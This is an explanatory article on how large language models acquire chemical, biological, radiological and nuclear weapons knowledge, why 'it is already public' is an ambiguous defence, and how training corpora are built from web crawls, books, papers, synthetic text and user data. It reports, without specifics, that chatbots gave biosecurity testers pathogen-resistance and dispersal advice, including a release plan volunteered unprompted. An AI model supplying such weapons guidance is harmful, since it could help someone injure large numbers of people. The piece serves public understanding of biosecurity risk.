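# Where AI models get their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and how much of it is public

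## The claim that the information is already public

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on enormous quantities of text. The models can then answer questions on nearly every subject the text covers. Some of it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Specialists use the abbreviation for both the weapons and the knowledge needed to make them. Since about 2023, companies, officials and scientists have disagreed over how much a chatbot with this knowledge could help someone carry out an attack. A recurring argument is that the information is already public, so the model adds little or nothing.

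The reply received wide publicity in April 2026, after the New York Times published Dance's investigation, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. According to The Star's reprint, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), biosecurity experts, some of whom test models for the companies, had shown the Times more than a dozen chatbot conversations. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that a chatbot he was testing before its release had explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and then, unprompted, had given a plan for releasing the pathogen. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared answers from OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models on dispersal, livestock disease and a toxin. A scientist who asked not to be named had requested a protocol for a virus from Google's Deep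 Research tool and received 8,000 words. He thought the text was partly wrong but would still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

The companies' answers are often misreported. All three told the Times that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Only Google also called the material public. *‘Deviousness and cunning’*, in Inc. magazine, quotes its statement that "the information is publicly available, and the outputs lack actionable specificity". OpenAI argued that information was public in a different case, in which police accused a physician in India of trying to extract a toxin for an attack. The physician had consulted ChatGPT, and the company said that, according to public reports, he had looked for information that was already accessible online. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford argued instead that plausible-sounding text is far from what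 a person would need to act.

Within a day or so, news reports were treating the three answers as one. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) attributed the claim of public availability to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Inc. attributed it to "AI companies", although its article quoted Google and Anthropic separately and noted that OpenAI had not replied. The attribution fits Anthropic especially poorly, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that it "was never true" that Google could supply everything a weapon-maker needs.

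Google's sentence combines two independent defences, that the answer is too vague to act on and that the information is already public. The first matters more, because a vague answer is harmless whether or not the same words appear on a website, and an answer precise enough to act on does not become harmless because a patient reader could have pieced it together elsewhere.

Outsiders can't check either claim. The Times withheld the names of pathogens and other particulars, for good reason, and it was Google's own biologists who found that the answers were public and harmless. The transcripts are also limited as evidence of danger. Specialists wrote the prompts, knew what to ask and chose which conversations to share, so little can be learned from the results about what a beginner would get or could do with it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to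 a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. He was more worried about experienced people with the same tools.

### How a model comes by its information

Developers train a model on a collection of documents called a corpus. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict each next fragment of text in the corpus. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. These numbers store what the model has learned, and it does not look up the original documents.

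Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller dataset. A developer may use it to make a model follow instructions or decline certain requests, and a law firm may use it to teach a model the firm's drafting style. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access, while others release open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, including by fine-tuning it on data the original developer never saw.

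*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that developers who release a model's weights do not necessarily release its training data. Developers usually disclose the size of the corpus, its main sources and the date collection stopped, but only a few projects publish the documents themselves. So for most commercial models, nobody outside the company can look up whether a given text was in the corpus.

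The last term, dual-use, describes knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said in a September 2026 Financial Times article, also published in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make the antidote or the vaccine. If a developer removed from the training data everything a weapon-maker could use, it would also lose much of microbiology and toxicology.

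### What speaks for the claim

Much of the claim is correct. The best-documented training corpora consist mostly of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose main pretraining mix holds about 6 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Web pages make up 76.1 per cent of it, academic documents 13.6 per cent and computer code 6.89 per cent. The web pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of copied pages that most developers use. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. Olmo 3 is only one model, and companies that keep their corpora private may use a different mix, but no one seriously disputes that most training text comes from the web.

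Researchers publish their methods so that others can repeat them, and much of that literature is free to read. The Times noted that protocols once confined to journals have spread across the internet. Amodei, who disagrees with the claim, grants that genomes are freely available. The claim also reflects a sensible reluctance to restrict models needlessly. *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (2024), written by Ian Stewart for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, considers a model that breaks a production process into steps and lists the materials, equipment and expertise. Stewart reasoned that books and websites probably contain that already, so the model would add little, and blocking such answers would be disproportionate in most cases. He also noted that restricted models often fail the nonproliferation researchers who need to analyse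 text on these subjects.

A person who says "it's all on the internet" raises the fair question of what the model adds to what people could already do. But facts about a corpus as a whole do not settle where a particular answer came from. The few documents that would matter most to a weapon-maker would be a tiny fraction of 6 trillion tokens, so adding or removing them would not noticeably change a figure like 76.1 per cent.

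### Six things that "public" can mean

A harmless, invented example makes the differences easier to see. A small mill runs a fifty-year-old loom whose maker closed long ago. The cloth has started to come out with a faint bar across it every few centimetres because a tooth is worn in the gears that draw the cloth forward. The remedy could be found in any of six places.

| Status of the information | In the loom's case | Who can get it |
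|---|---|---|
| On the open web | A collector's page describes the fault | Anyone with a browser |
| Published, but paywalled or only in print | A trade journal covered it in 1974 | Anyone who pays, or who visits the right library |
| Available on registration | A parts dealer keeps service bulletins behind a login | Anyone whom the dealer accepts |
| Leaked or withdrawn, but still copied | The rights holder took the service manual offline, and enthusiasts still pass it around | Anyone who knows where to ask |
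| Held under secrecy or ownership | The firm that bought the patents has the test reports | The firm's staff |
| Never written down | A retired fitter knows by feel how much play the gears should have | Whoever worked beside him |

People call information in the first row "public" and, when it suits their argument, information in the next three rows as well. A stricter term is "publicly accessible", which means that an ordinary person can obtain the information without clearance, affiliation or special permission. The collector's page passes that test. The 1974 article does too, but getting it requires a fee or a train ticket, and that cost should be noted separately because it determines how many people will bother. The dealer's bulletins pass only if the dealer accepts everyone. Much CBRN information belongs in the row on secrecy and ownership, because governments, publishers and companies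 all withhold material.

Information can also move between rows. In 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but the whole model leaked online within days. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes the two senators' complaint that it was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world". Whether something is public therefore depends on the date, and a later takedown does not reliably reverse a leak.

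The bottom row, tacit knowledge, differs from the others because no permission or payment would give someone access to it. It is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down in full. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives as examples the subtle visual cues that show when a reaction is ready and the parts of a protocol that nobody bothers to record. Amodei's denial rests partly on tacit knowledge and partly on "certain key steps" that he says a search engine would not turn up. He does not name the steps, and could not responsibly do so, so readers have to take the company's assertion on trust, as they did with Google's.

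### Four questions in one

Someone who calls a chatbot's answer "public information" has addressed one question and usually means to have disposed of four:

1. Was the information public?
2. Was it in the corpus?
3. Did the model learn it?
4. Could this user have found and understood it without the model?

The loom example shows how easily the answers can differ. Suppose the collector's page is freely available online. Common Crawl only samples the web, so its crawler may have missed the page, or the collector may have posted it after the developer stopped gathering data. Either way, the information would be public but missing from the corpus. The reverse also happens. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, but a developer could license the dealer's bulletins directly, and the corpus would then contain text that the mill's owner couldn't find with a search engine.

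A model may learn nothing usable from a single page among the billions in its training data, and may then explain the loom's fault confidently but wrongly. A model that never saw anything about this loom might still get it right. If it has learned from other machines that evenly spaced marks point to a part that turns once per interval, it can infer that the gears are the cause. A chatbot with a search tool can also fetch the collector's page when asked, without having learned anything about looms. In 2024, Stewart warned that models might come to draw on specialist data in this way while answering.

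Unlike the others, the fourth question has an answer that depends on the person. The mill's owner sees bars in her cloth. Suppose the collector's page is in German and uses a fitter's term for the fault. She could search for weeks and pass over the page twice, while a trained loom mechanic would find it in ten minutes. The model saves the mechanic a little time, but it makes the difference between a repaired loom and an idle one for the owner, even though every fact in its answer was already on the open web.

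Concern about chatbots and weapons is mostly about their ability to guide someone through a process. Anthropic's post describes an internet "cluttered with contradictory and misleading information" and notes that a website cannot help a person who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. Amodei compares the model to technical support that stays with a customer over weeks. Stewart thought an outline of a production process was hardly worth blocking, but he treated troubleshooting as a separate matter. In troubleshooting, a user describes what went wrong, or uploads a log file or a photograph, and the model diagnoses the problem. He pointed out that export controls already cover such technical assistance for weapons and dual-use technology, so a model that gives it to a foreign national might breach them.

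It matters how easy information is to understand, as well as how easy it is to find. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had made such requests over the previous year. OpenAI employees reportedly judged that high-school biology students could have followed some of the answers. This secondhand judgement is about how the answers read, and doesn't establish that anyone could have carried them out. The Decoder called it an open question whether chatbots create new risks with fast, tailored knowledge or "simply make it easier" to find information that is already public. The word "simply" understates the effect of easier finding, which was the whole benefit for the mill's owner.

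Researchers have run trials to measure how large that benefit is for weapons. They call it uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. The results differ by year, model and task. In September 2026, Relman told the Financial Times that scientists still had not reached a consensus on the level of risk that AI poses in biology.

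## How web pages become a training corpus

A model can learn from the collector's page about the worn loom gear only if a crawler copies the page and the copy survives several rounds of selection. In the best-documented projects, developers discard more than 98 per cent of the web documents they start with. They choose what to keep mainly by how the text reads and how well small test models perform after training on it. Only some developers also remove hazardous text, which is a separate step.

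### Crawling, and the sites that refuse

A crawler is a program that downloads a page, collects the links on it and downloads the linked pages. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that crawling takes considerable resources and expertise, so many developers start from Common Crawl instead. Common Crawl has collected pages since 2007 and releases them in batches called snapshots. It had released about 100 by mid-2024. A page that many others link to may appear in dozens of snapshots, while a page with few links to it may appear in none.

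Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch, but developers obey it by choice. The file also addresses crawlers by name, so an owner who blocks one company's crawler may still admit Common Crawl's, and the pages can then reach any developer who uses the archive. Owners usually block crawlers to protect their copyright and income. The New York Times, for example, blocked OpenAI's crawler and sued the company for using its articles (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025, *Getting Your Indices in a Row*). A block is therefore very weak evidence about whether the pages are dangerous.

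Login pages and paywalls stop a crawler more firmly, because it has no account. The crawler that gathered academic papers for *Olmo 3* identified itself, obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. It still collected 238 million distinct PDF files, because its developers pointed it at academic sites and paper repositories. If a researcher posts a free copy of an article on a university page, a crawler like this can collect that copy even when the publisher's version is behind a paywall.

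### From page to plain text

Much of a web page is menus, adverts, cookie notices and formatting code, so extraction software tries to isolate the main text. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made plain-text version of each page, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too much of the clutter. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained small models on text from three extractors and scored them on 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result. Training on the ready-made text gave a score of 20.7, while training on text from two stricter extractors gave 24.1 and 24.5.

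Stricter extraction also discards more text. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that removing only the formatting code left about 100 billion tokens per crawl, while a strict extractor left 45 billion. Much of the difference was presumably junk, but no one can check that many pages by eye. Even careful extractors keep different amounts of text. *AICC* (2025) reports that two of them left 372 billion and 317 billion tokens after identical filtering.

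A scanned document is a picture, so software that reads a page's code finds no text in it. A scan of the 1974 trade-journal article about the loom would be lost at this stage unless the developer had a separate tool for recognising text in images. The Olmo 3 developers used one on their PDFs. Of the 238 million files, 160 million remained after language checks, spam checks and text recognition, and 108 million after further cleaning. The last round of cleaning removed documents that were more than 30 per cent tables or more than 20 per cent numbers, which made it more likely to remove a data sheet than an essay.

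### Language and layout

Next, a small classifier predicts each page's language. FineWeb, the corpus that Penedo and colleagues built at the company Hugging Face, keeps only pages that score at least 0.65 for English. Olmo 3's web text and the newer corpus *CuraWeb* (2026) are also English only. All three would exclude the collector's page because it is in German.

Languages other than English have their own corpora, but there is less text to draw on. Portuguese makes up only 1 to 2 per cent of a web crawl. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese, drawn from the web archive Arquivo.pt. FineWeb had 15 trillion tokens at its release. A public page in a smaller language may therefore be in one model's corpus and missing from another's.

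Developers next filter pages using simple rules about layout. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67 per cent of them are shorter than 30 characters. These rules are meant to remove menus and keyword spam, but they can also remove parts lists and tables of machine settings. FineWeb also drops any page that contains a curly bracket, which removes stray website code along with many pages about programming. Developers compensate by adding code from other sources.

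Another team could reasonably choose different filtering rules. *SWEb* (2024) reports that its pipeline, built for a corpus of Scandinavian languages, kept 62 per cent more documents than FineWeb's did from the same input. Layout rules, language identification and a blocklist of spam and adult sites together cut the documents for Olmo 3 from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion.

### Removing duplicates

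Crawled web text contains many duplicates because crawlers return to the same page, sites republish each other's articles, and the same legal notice appears on thousands of pages. Developers remove these duplicates, which waste training compute and make a model more likely to memorise passages word for word.

Exact copies are easy to find because software can reduce each document to a short code, and identical documents get identical codes. Removing exact copies alone cut CuraWeb from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Finding near-copies requires a statistical method called MinHash. In FineWeb's version, software splits each page into overlapping sequences of five words and computes 112 numbers from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any one group. If *s* is the share of word sequences that two pages have in common, the chance of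 a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77 per cent for pages that share three-quarters of their sequences and about 5 per cent for pages that share half. The software will therefore usually keep both an article and another that quotes it at length.

Removing more duplicates does not always give a better corpus. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, working backwards from the newest, and the oldest snapshots lost up to 90 per cent of their text. They then trained separate models on the kept and removed text from one old snapshot, and the removed text produced the better model. Most of the good pages had been removed because later snapshots also contained them, and the remaining text contained many adverts and lists of keywords. When they instead removed duplicates only within each snapshot, they kept 20 trillion tokens rather than 4 trillion.

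A page that Common Crawl copied in thirty snapshots can therefore appear in FineWeb thirty times. The Olmo 3 developers removed duplicates across the whole collection, reducing it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and planned to repeat the best pages later.

### Scoring for quality

By this stage the text is mostly readable, and developers use a classifier to select the best training material. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents. Half were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, which served as examples of good text. The other half were ordinary web pages. The team then kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of documents. This worked better than keeping 15 or 20 per cent, and much better than using Wikipedia for the examples of good text.

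FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, used the ratings to train a classifier that takes less compute to run, and kept pages that scored at least 3. They prompted the language model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

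Both classifiers probably score a clear explanation for beginners higher than a terse specialist note. The collector's page might score well if it were in English, but the parts dealer's service bulletins might not. The cut-off score matters as much as the standard. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, accepted FineWeb-Edu pages with a score of 2, which gave them 4.8 trillion tokens, according to Altemir Mariñas and colleagues. The stricter version has 1.3 trillion.

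| Corpus | Start of the count | End of the count | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline (Li and colleagues) | 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion tokens | 1.6% |
| FineWeb (Penedo and colleagues) | 36 trillion tokens, after language and basic quality filters | 15 trillion tokens | 42% |
| FineWeb-Edu (Penedo and colleagues) | 15 trillion tokens, all of FineWeb | 1.3 trillion tokens | 9% |
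| Web pages in *Olmo 3* | 252.6 billion documents | 3.15 billion documents | 1.2% |
| *CuraWeb* | 184.9 billion documents | 39.1 billion documents, before quality selection | 21% |

The percentages can't be compared across rows because each count starts and stops at a different stage. They also understate a good page's chance of being kept, because many of the removed documents were copies of pages that survived and many others were spam. FineWeb has kept growing as new snapshots come out, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts it at more than 18.5 trillion tokens.

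### Mixing in other sources

Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use. Most add computer code, encyclopedias and academic papers to the web pages, and some add books and text that they license or commission. The 20.7-trillion-token corpus in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) combines web crawls with code, PDF documents and large amounts of synthetic text, which is written by other models. Li and colleagues found that adding a blend of Wikipedia, books, code and papers improved models trained on weaker web corpora but slightly hurt a model trained on their own heavily filtered corpus.

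To set the proportions, the Olmo 3 developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of tests, and used that mixture at full scale. It contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Academic documents rose from about 10 per cent of the available text to 13.6 per cent of the mix. A collection of mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion, so the average page was included more than four times.

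*Olmo 3* also describes repeating web pages according to their quality score. In its example, the bottom 40 per cent of pages on a topic are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. A count of documents in the corpus therefore can't show how often each one was used in training.

### Why deleted pages persist

A snapshot records the web on the day of the crawl. If an owner deletes a page in 2020, the copy in a 2019 snapshot remains, and developers keep using old snapshots for years. CuraWeb, a 2026 corpus, draws on snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Li and colleagues used everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023.

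Developers also reuse each other's processed text. The Olmo 3 developers took much of their raw web text directly from the collection Li and colleagues had extracted. Removing a page from Common Crawl's archive would not remove it from text that other groups had already downloaded.

Editing a web page can remove text from a training corpus when deleting the page would not. When the Olmo 3 developers found several near-identical versions of a page, they kept the most recent. If an owner had removed one sensitive paragraph from a long article, the edited version would probably have replaced the original. But if the owner had deleted the whole article, the last copy before the deletion would have been the most recent and would have stayed in the corpus. FineWeb can hold both versions of an edited article because it removes duplicates only within a snapshot.

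A robots.txt opt-out normally applies only to future crawls. Apertus's developers applied opt-outs retroactively, removing text collected in older crawls from every website that had opted out of AI crawlers as of January 2025. A website that had disappeared by then presumably had no robots.txt file to check.

### Annealing

Up to this point, the selection mostly favours general, readable prose. Developers can bring specialised text back in during annealing, also called midtraining. During pretraining, they gradually lower the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. For annealing, they typically raise the rate again, switch to a much smaller and more selective mix of text, and then lower the rate to zero or close to it.

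*Olmo 3* explains that a valuable source too small to make a difference among trillions of tokens can still make one in a short final stage of training. Its developers tested candidate sources in trial runs of 10 billion tokens, half from the candidate and half from ordinary web pages. One run with 5 billion tokens of mathematics, less than 0.1 per cent of the size of the main pretraining mix, raised the model's score on a test of school word problems by 38 points. The comparison was with the same model before the run, so part of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than the mathematics.

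The effect on general knowledge was smaller. Adding multiple-choice questions made from Reddit threads raised scores on a broad knowledge test by about 3 points, compared with a run on web pages alone. Annealing text can evidently teach a skill or question format quickly, but these trials are weaker evidence that it teaches facts nearly as quickly.

The numbers are easiest to follow for a model whose training recipe is fully published. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a family of such models at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They wanted to study what happens when developers remove dual-use biology from the training data. Their comparison model, which had nothing removed from its data, was pretrained on about 500 billion tokens from the corpus of Li and colleagues. Those tokens came from 409,935,485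 documents, roughly one for every 490 in the original pool of 200 billion.

Annealing added 50 billion tokens:

| Source | Billions of tokens | Share of the annealing mix |
|---|---|---|
| More web pages from the same corpus | 25.00 | 50.0% |
| Academic papers | 11.45 | 22.9% |
| Instructions with answers | 8.43 | 16.9% |
| Wikipedia | 3.68 | 7.4% |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 1.41 | 2.8% |
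| Small biology, chemistry and physics sets | 0.03 | 0.1% |

The academic papers make up only 2.1 per cent of all 550 billion tokens, but nearly a quarter of the text in annealing, the last eleventh of training. Each training step processed about 4.2 million tokens. If the researchers had spread the papers evenly through the 119,209 steps of pretraining, the papers would have supplied about 96,000 tokens per step. Instead, they supplied about 960,000 tokens in each of the 11,921 steps of annealing. This gave the papers ten times as much influence on each adjustment to the model, and no long stretch of ordinary web text followed to dilute the effect.

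This mix contains more science than usual because O'Brien and colleagues wanted a comparison model that knew a good deal of biology. The Olmo 3 developers instead cut academic documents from 13.6 per cent of the pretraining mix to 5 per cent of the midtraining mix, and raised mathematics and code to about 39 per cent. The material that annealing emphasises depends on the tests the developer wants the model to do well on.

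The label "academic papers" can also mislead. The collection's 31 million entries average about 370 tokens, roughly the length of an abstract. Even if full articles were only 4,000 tokens long, fewer than one entry in ten could be complete. The rest would have to be abstracts or fragments, and an abstract gives the findings but little or nothing about how to repeat the work.

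## Training material from outside the open web

The developers of Olmo 3, FineWeb and similar corpora publish how they built them, and almost all the text they use is free to read online. Most commercial developers publish far less. Much of what outsiders know about their corpora comes from copyright lawsuits, because a court can make a company hand over internal emails and make its engineers testify under oath. Because those suits are about permission and payment, they show what kinds of text the companies trained on, but not whether any of it would help someone make a weapon.

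### Books, pirated and bought

Anthropic started with pirated books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic. One of the company's founders downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books, in early 2021. In June 2021, the company took at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a much larger pirate library, and in July 2022 it took at least two million from another. These figures include duplicates, and one plaintiff's novel appeared five times.

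In 2024 Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, who wrote to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and then bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Price (2026), in *Washington Post*, a digest of that newspaper's report on the unsealed court papers, quotes an internal planning document: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

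Anthropic did not necessarily train a model on every book in its library. It planned to keep every copy indefinitely, and its engineers selected books for each training run. Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had trained two models on different subsets of the scanned books, each a fraction of the total, and various models on portions of the pirated collections. His June 2025 order does not list the titles in each training mix. Anthropic had given the authors suing it a spreadsheet showing the contents of several mixes, then took it back, and the two sides were still arguing over it when he ruled.

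Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also found fair use in scanning books the company had bought, but not in building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic agreed that August to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, according to Post Reports, the Washington Post's podcast.

Meta obtained books in a similar way. Thirteen authors sued the company over its Llama models in Kadrey v. Meta, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how Meta acquired the books. Meta first tried to license them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers often did not hold the necessary rights, some never replied, and only one named a price. Meanwhile,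 in October 2022, Meta had downloaded LibGen to find out whether its books were worth training on. In spring 2023, after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to use them. It confirmed that LibGen already contained most of what certain publishers had to offer, and stopped negotiating. In early 2024 it downloaded a larger compilation of pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that neither side disputed that Meta added the downloaded books to Llama's training data.

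So two leading developers trained on books that people could not legally read for free. Their competitors wanted the same long, well-edited text and may well have trained on such books too, though neither case proves that they did.

The two judges relied on different accounts of how much of a book a model retains. Alsup assumed, without needing to decide, that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, as the authors claimed. Chhabria had test results from both sides' experts. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training text and never got more than 50 tokens from the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens from the Llama model most prone to such repetition in 60 per cent of her tests, and agreed that no model could reproduce a significant percentage of a book.

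Those tests don't show that Llama learned little from the books, because a model can learn facts from a text without being able to recite it. Meta had trained its models not to repeat protected text, so the tests partly measured how well that training worked. Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts, so neither side had much reason to test whether Llama had learned the facts.

Books complicate the question of public access only slightly. Most of them, like the 1974 article about the loom, are available to the public but take some money and time to get. If a model has learned from a book, its user also doesn't need to know which book to ask for.

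AI companies may train models on more printed material in future. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they increasingly look beyond the open internet for good writing, and described a Dutch dealer in old and rare books who had received an emailed request for books in bulk. The sender did not mention AI or say what the books were for, so the link to model training is a guess.

### Journal articles

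Scientific articles matter more than novels for what a model knows about pathogens or toxins, but the evidence that models trained on them is weaker. The Kadrey case mostly involved fiction writers. ČT24's *Velký vydavatel vědeckých časopisů žaluje Metu kvůli zneužití obsahu*, a Czech report, quotes the journal Nature as saying only that people generally assume both paywalled and free research papers were among the billions of pages that models trained on.

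In their *Class Action Complaint*, filed in May 2026, Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette and others (2026) accuse Meta of downloading millions of books and journal articles from pirate sites to train Llama. They also allege that Common Crawl's archive contains text from behind paywalls, including works from a subscription library that was the third-largest source in C4, Google's filtered version of the archive. If they are right, paywalls block crawlers less reliably than they appear to. The complaint quotes Common Crawl's director as answering critics that publishers who object should not have put their content on the internet.

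The publishers' allegations vary in strength. They note that the copyright symbol appears more than 200 million times in C4, but this is weak evidence because the symbol is at the bottom of many ordinary pages that anyone can read. Their claims about pirate sites rest partly on Meta's internal messages, which are better evidence. The case is at an early stage. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Chhabria ruled the suit related to the Kadrey case, which puts it on track to join that litigation.

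The complaint also shows that the word "public" can be ambiguous when it describes a dataset. When Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, it wrote that it had used "publicly available datasets exclusively". The publishers reply that those datasets included millions of pirated works. Chhabria's chronology complicates their claim, because he dates the decision to train on LibGen to that spring, after the first Llama was out. But the first Llama did train on Books3. People could freely download that dataset at the time, so Meta's description of it was accurate, though misleading about the books it contained.

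Meta reported that 82 per cent of the first Llama's training data came from two filtered versions of Common Crawl. The rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, science papers and answers from technical forums.

Licences are the lawful way to get paywalled text. The University of Alberta Library's *From Nature* quotes a report in Nature that AI developers are buying access to data sets containing research papers. Qubit's *A világ legnagyobb tudományos kiadója is beperli a Metát* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Nature's reporting, adds that a growing number of publishers are making such deals. *Researchers don't want any settlement between Meta and Elsevier* (Hochstrasser, 2026) points out that settling Elsevier's lawsuit against Meta could produce another licensing deal. That deal would be large, because Elsevier publishes more than half a million articles a year and, according to ČT24, has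 an archive of over 17 million documents.

Such a licence could change what a model learns, as well as how much. Most of the academic papers in O'Brien and colleagues' annealing mix were short enough to be abstracts. A publisher's archive has the full articles, including the methods sections, where scientists explain how they did the work. The public can read these too, for a fee. An outsider who knows that a licence exists can't tell from that alone which journals or years it covers, or whether the developer trained on the full text.

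### Writing and problems made to order

Alsup observed that Anthropic could have done without books by paying staff writers to produce good prose and engineers to improve bad prose, at greater expense. Developers do pay for such writing, mainly for the stages after pretraining. They hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists, often through contractors, to write questions, example answers and corrections to a model's mistakes. The practice is well known in the industry, but the contents of these datasets are mostly trade secrets, so outsiders can only infer what a dataset covers from what the finished model does well.

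Nearly all of this text was never on a web page, but the facts in it are often already published. A chemist who writes a model answer on reaction rates is probably restating a textbook. The exception is a specialist who writes down something she knows from practice. If a developer paid a retired loom fitter to describe how much play a loom's gears should have, the corpus would contain knowledge that nobody had ever published.

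Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write the answers. The developer supplies a problem and a way to check solutions. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts its parameters to make whatever led to a correct solution more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method well because software can check the result in seconds. Scientific problems are harder to use because the developer needs a known experimental result, a trustworthy simulation or a second model that grades the reasoning.

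A model trained this way may learn a method that no document in its corpus explains and that solves a whole class of problems. Such a skill has no written source, so the question of whether its source was public does not apply. Developers largely keep secret how far they have extended the technique from mathematics to laboratory science. The technique could therefore explain a model's unexpected competence, but outsiders can seldom confirm that it does.

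### Users' conversations and files

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of what they type becomes training data. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms let them train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out. Neither company trained on business customers' data by default. Uploaded files are part of the conversation, so the same rule generally applies to them.

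Terms of service set out what a company may do with users' conversations, but not which ones it selected, what it removed first or what a model learned from the rest. Those conversations could include an unpublished manuscript, a firm's test results or a document that the user had no right to share. A model probably retains nothing usable from a single upload or a single web page.

The conversations could matter more than the files, because articles and manuals mostly describe what worked. If the mill's owner tells a chatbot that she tightened the belt and the bars are still there, the exchange records a remedy that failed. Thousands of such exchanges would form a record of troubleshooting that exists nowhere on the open web. Outsiders cannot check whether any model has learned troubleshooting from being trained on them.

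### Text written by other models

Developers are open about training models on synthetic text, which is text generated by a model. JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained on large amounts of it. In some cases, a model rewrites a source in another form, and the developer trains on the new version. As a small example, the Olmo 3 developers turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. In other cases, the model generates text from what it learned in training, without a source.

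When a model writes training material from memory, that material can contain facts that another developer has filtered out of its own data. Suppose one developer trains a model on the collector's page about the loom. A second developer wants its model to know nothing about looms, so it removes every page about them from its web text. It then buys a few million practice questions on mechanical engineering written by the first developer's model, or uses that model to generate them. Some of the questions happen to be about a worn gear that leaves a mark at regular intervals, and the second model learns from them the fact that its developer removed.

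A list of banned websites would not catch model-written practice questions, because they did not come from a website. Software that looks for near-copies would miss them too, since the wording is new. A classifier that reads the text might recognise the subject, provided the developer runs it on the practice questions as well as the web pages. The route is limited, because a model passes on only what it writes about and may get the details wrong. The mechanism is clear, and developers' use of large amounts of synthetic text in training is documented, but it remains an inference that any particular piece of weapons knowledge has travelled this way.

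Synthetic text also carries knowledge between companies. A developer that has licensed a publisher's archive may sell access to its model, and another company may use that model's answers to train an open-weight model. The second company has never seen the archive and may believe that it trained only on public and synthetic text.

### Government data

The least public information on these weapons is held by governments, and the US government is now using commercial AI models on its classified networks. Earlier, most military AI tools ran only on unclassified networks, and Anthropic was the only major AI company whose products were available in classified settings, through third parties, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, which relayed Reuters. By 1 May 2026, the military had reached agreements with seven companies to use their AI, according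 to Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*.

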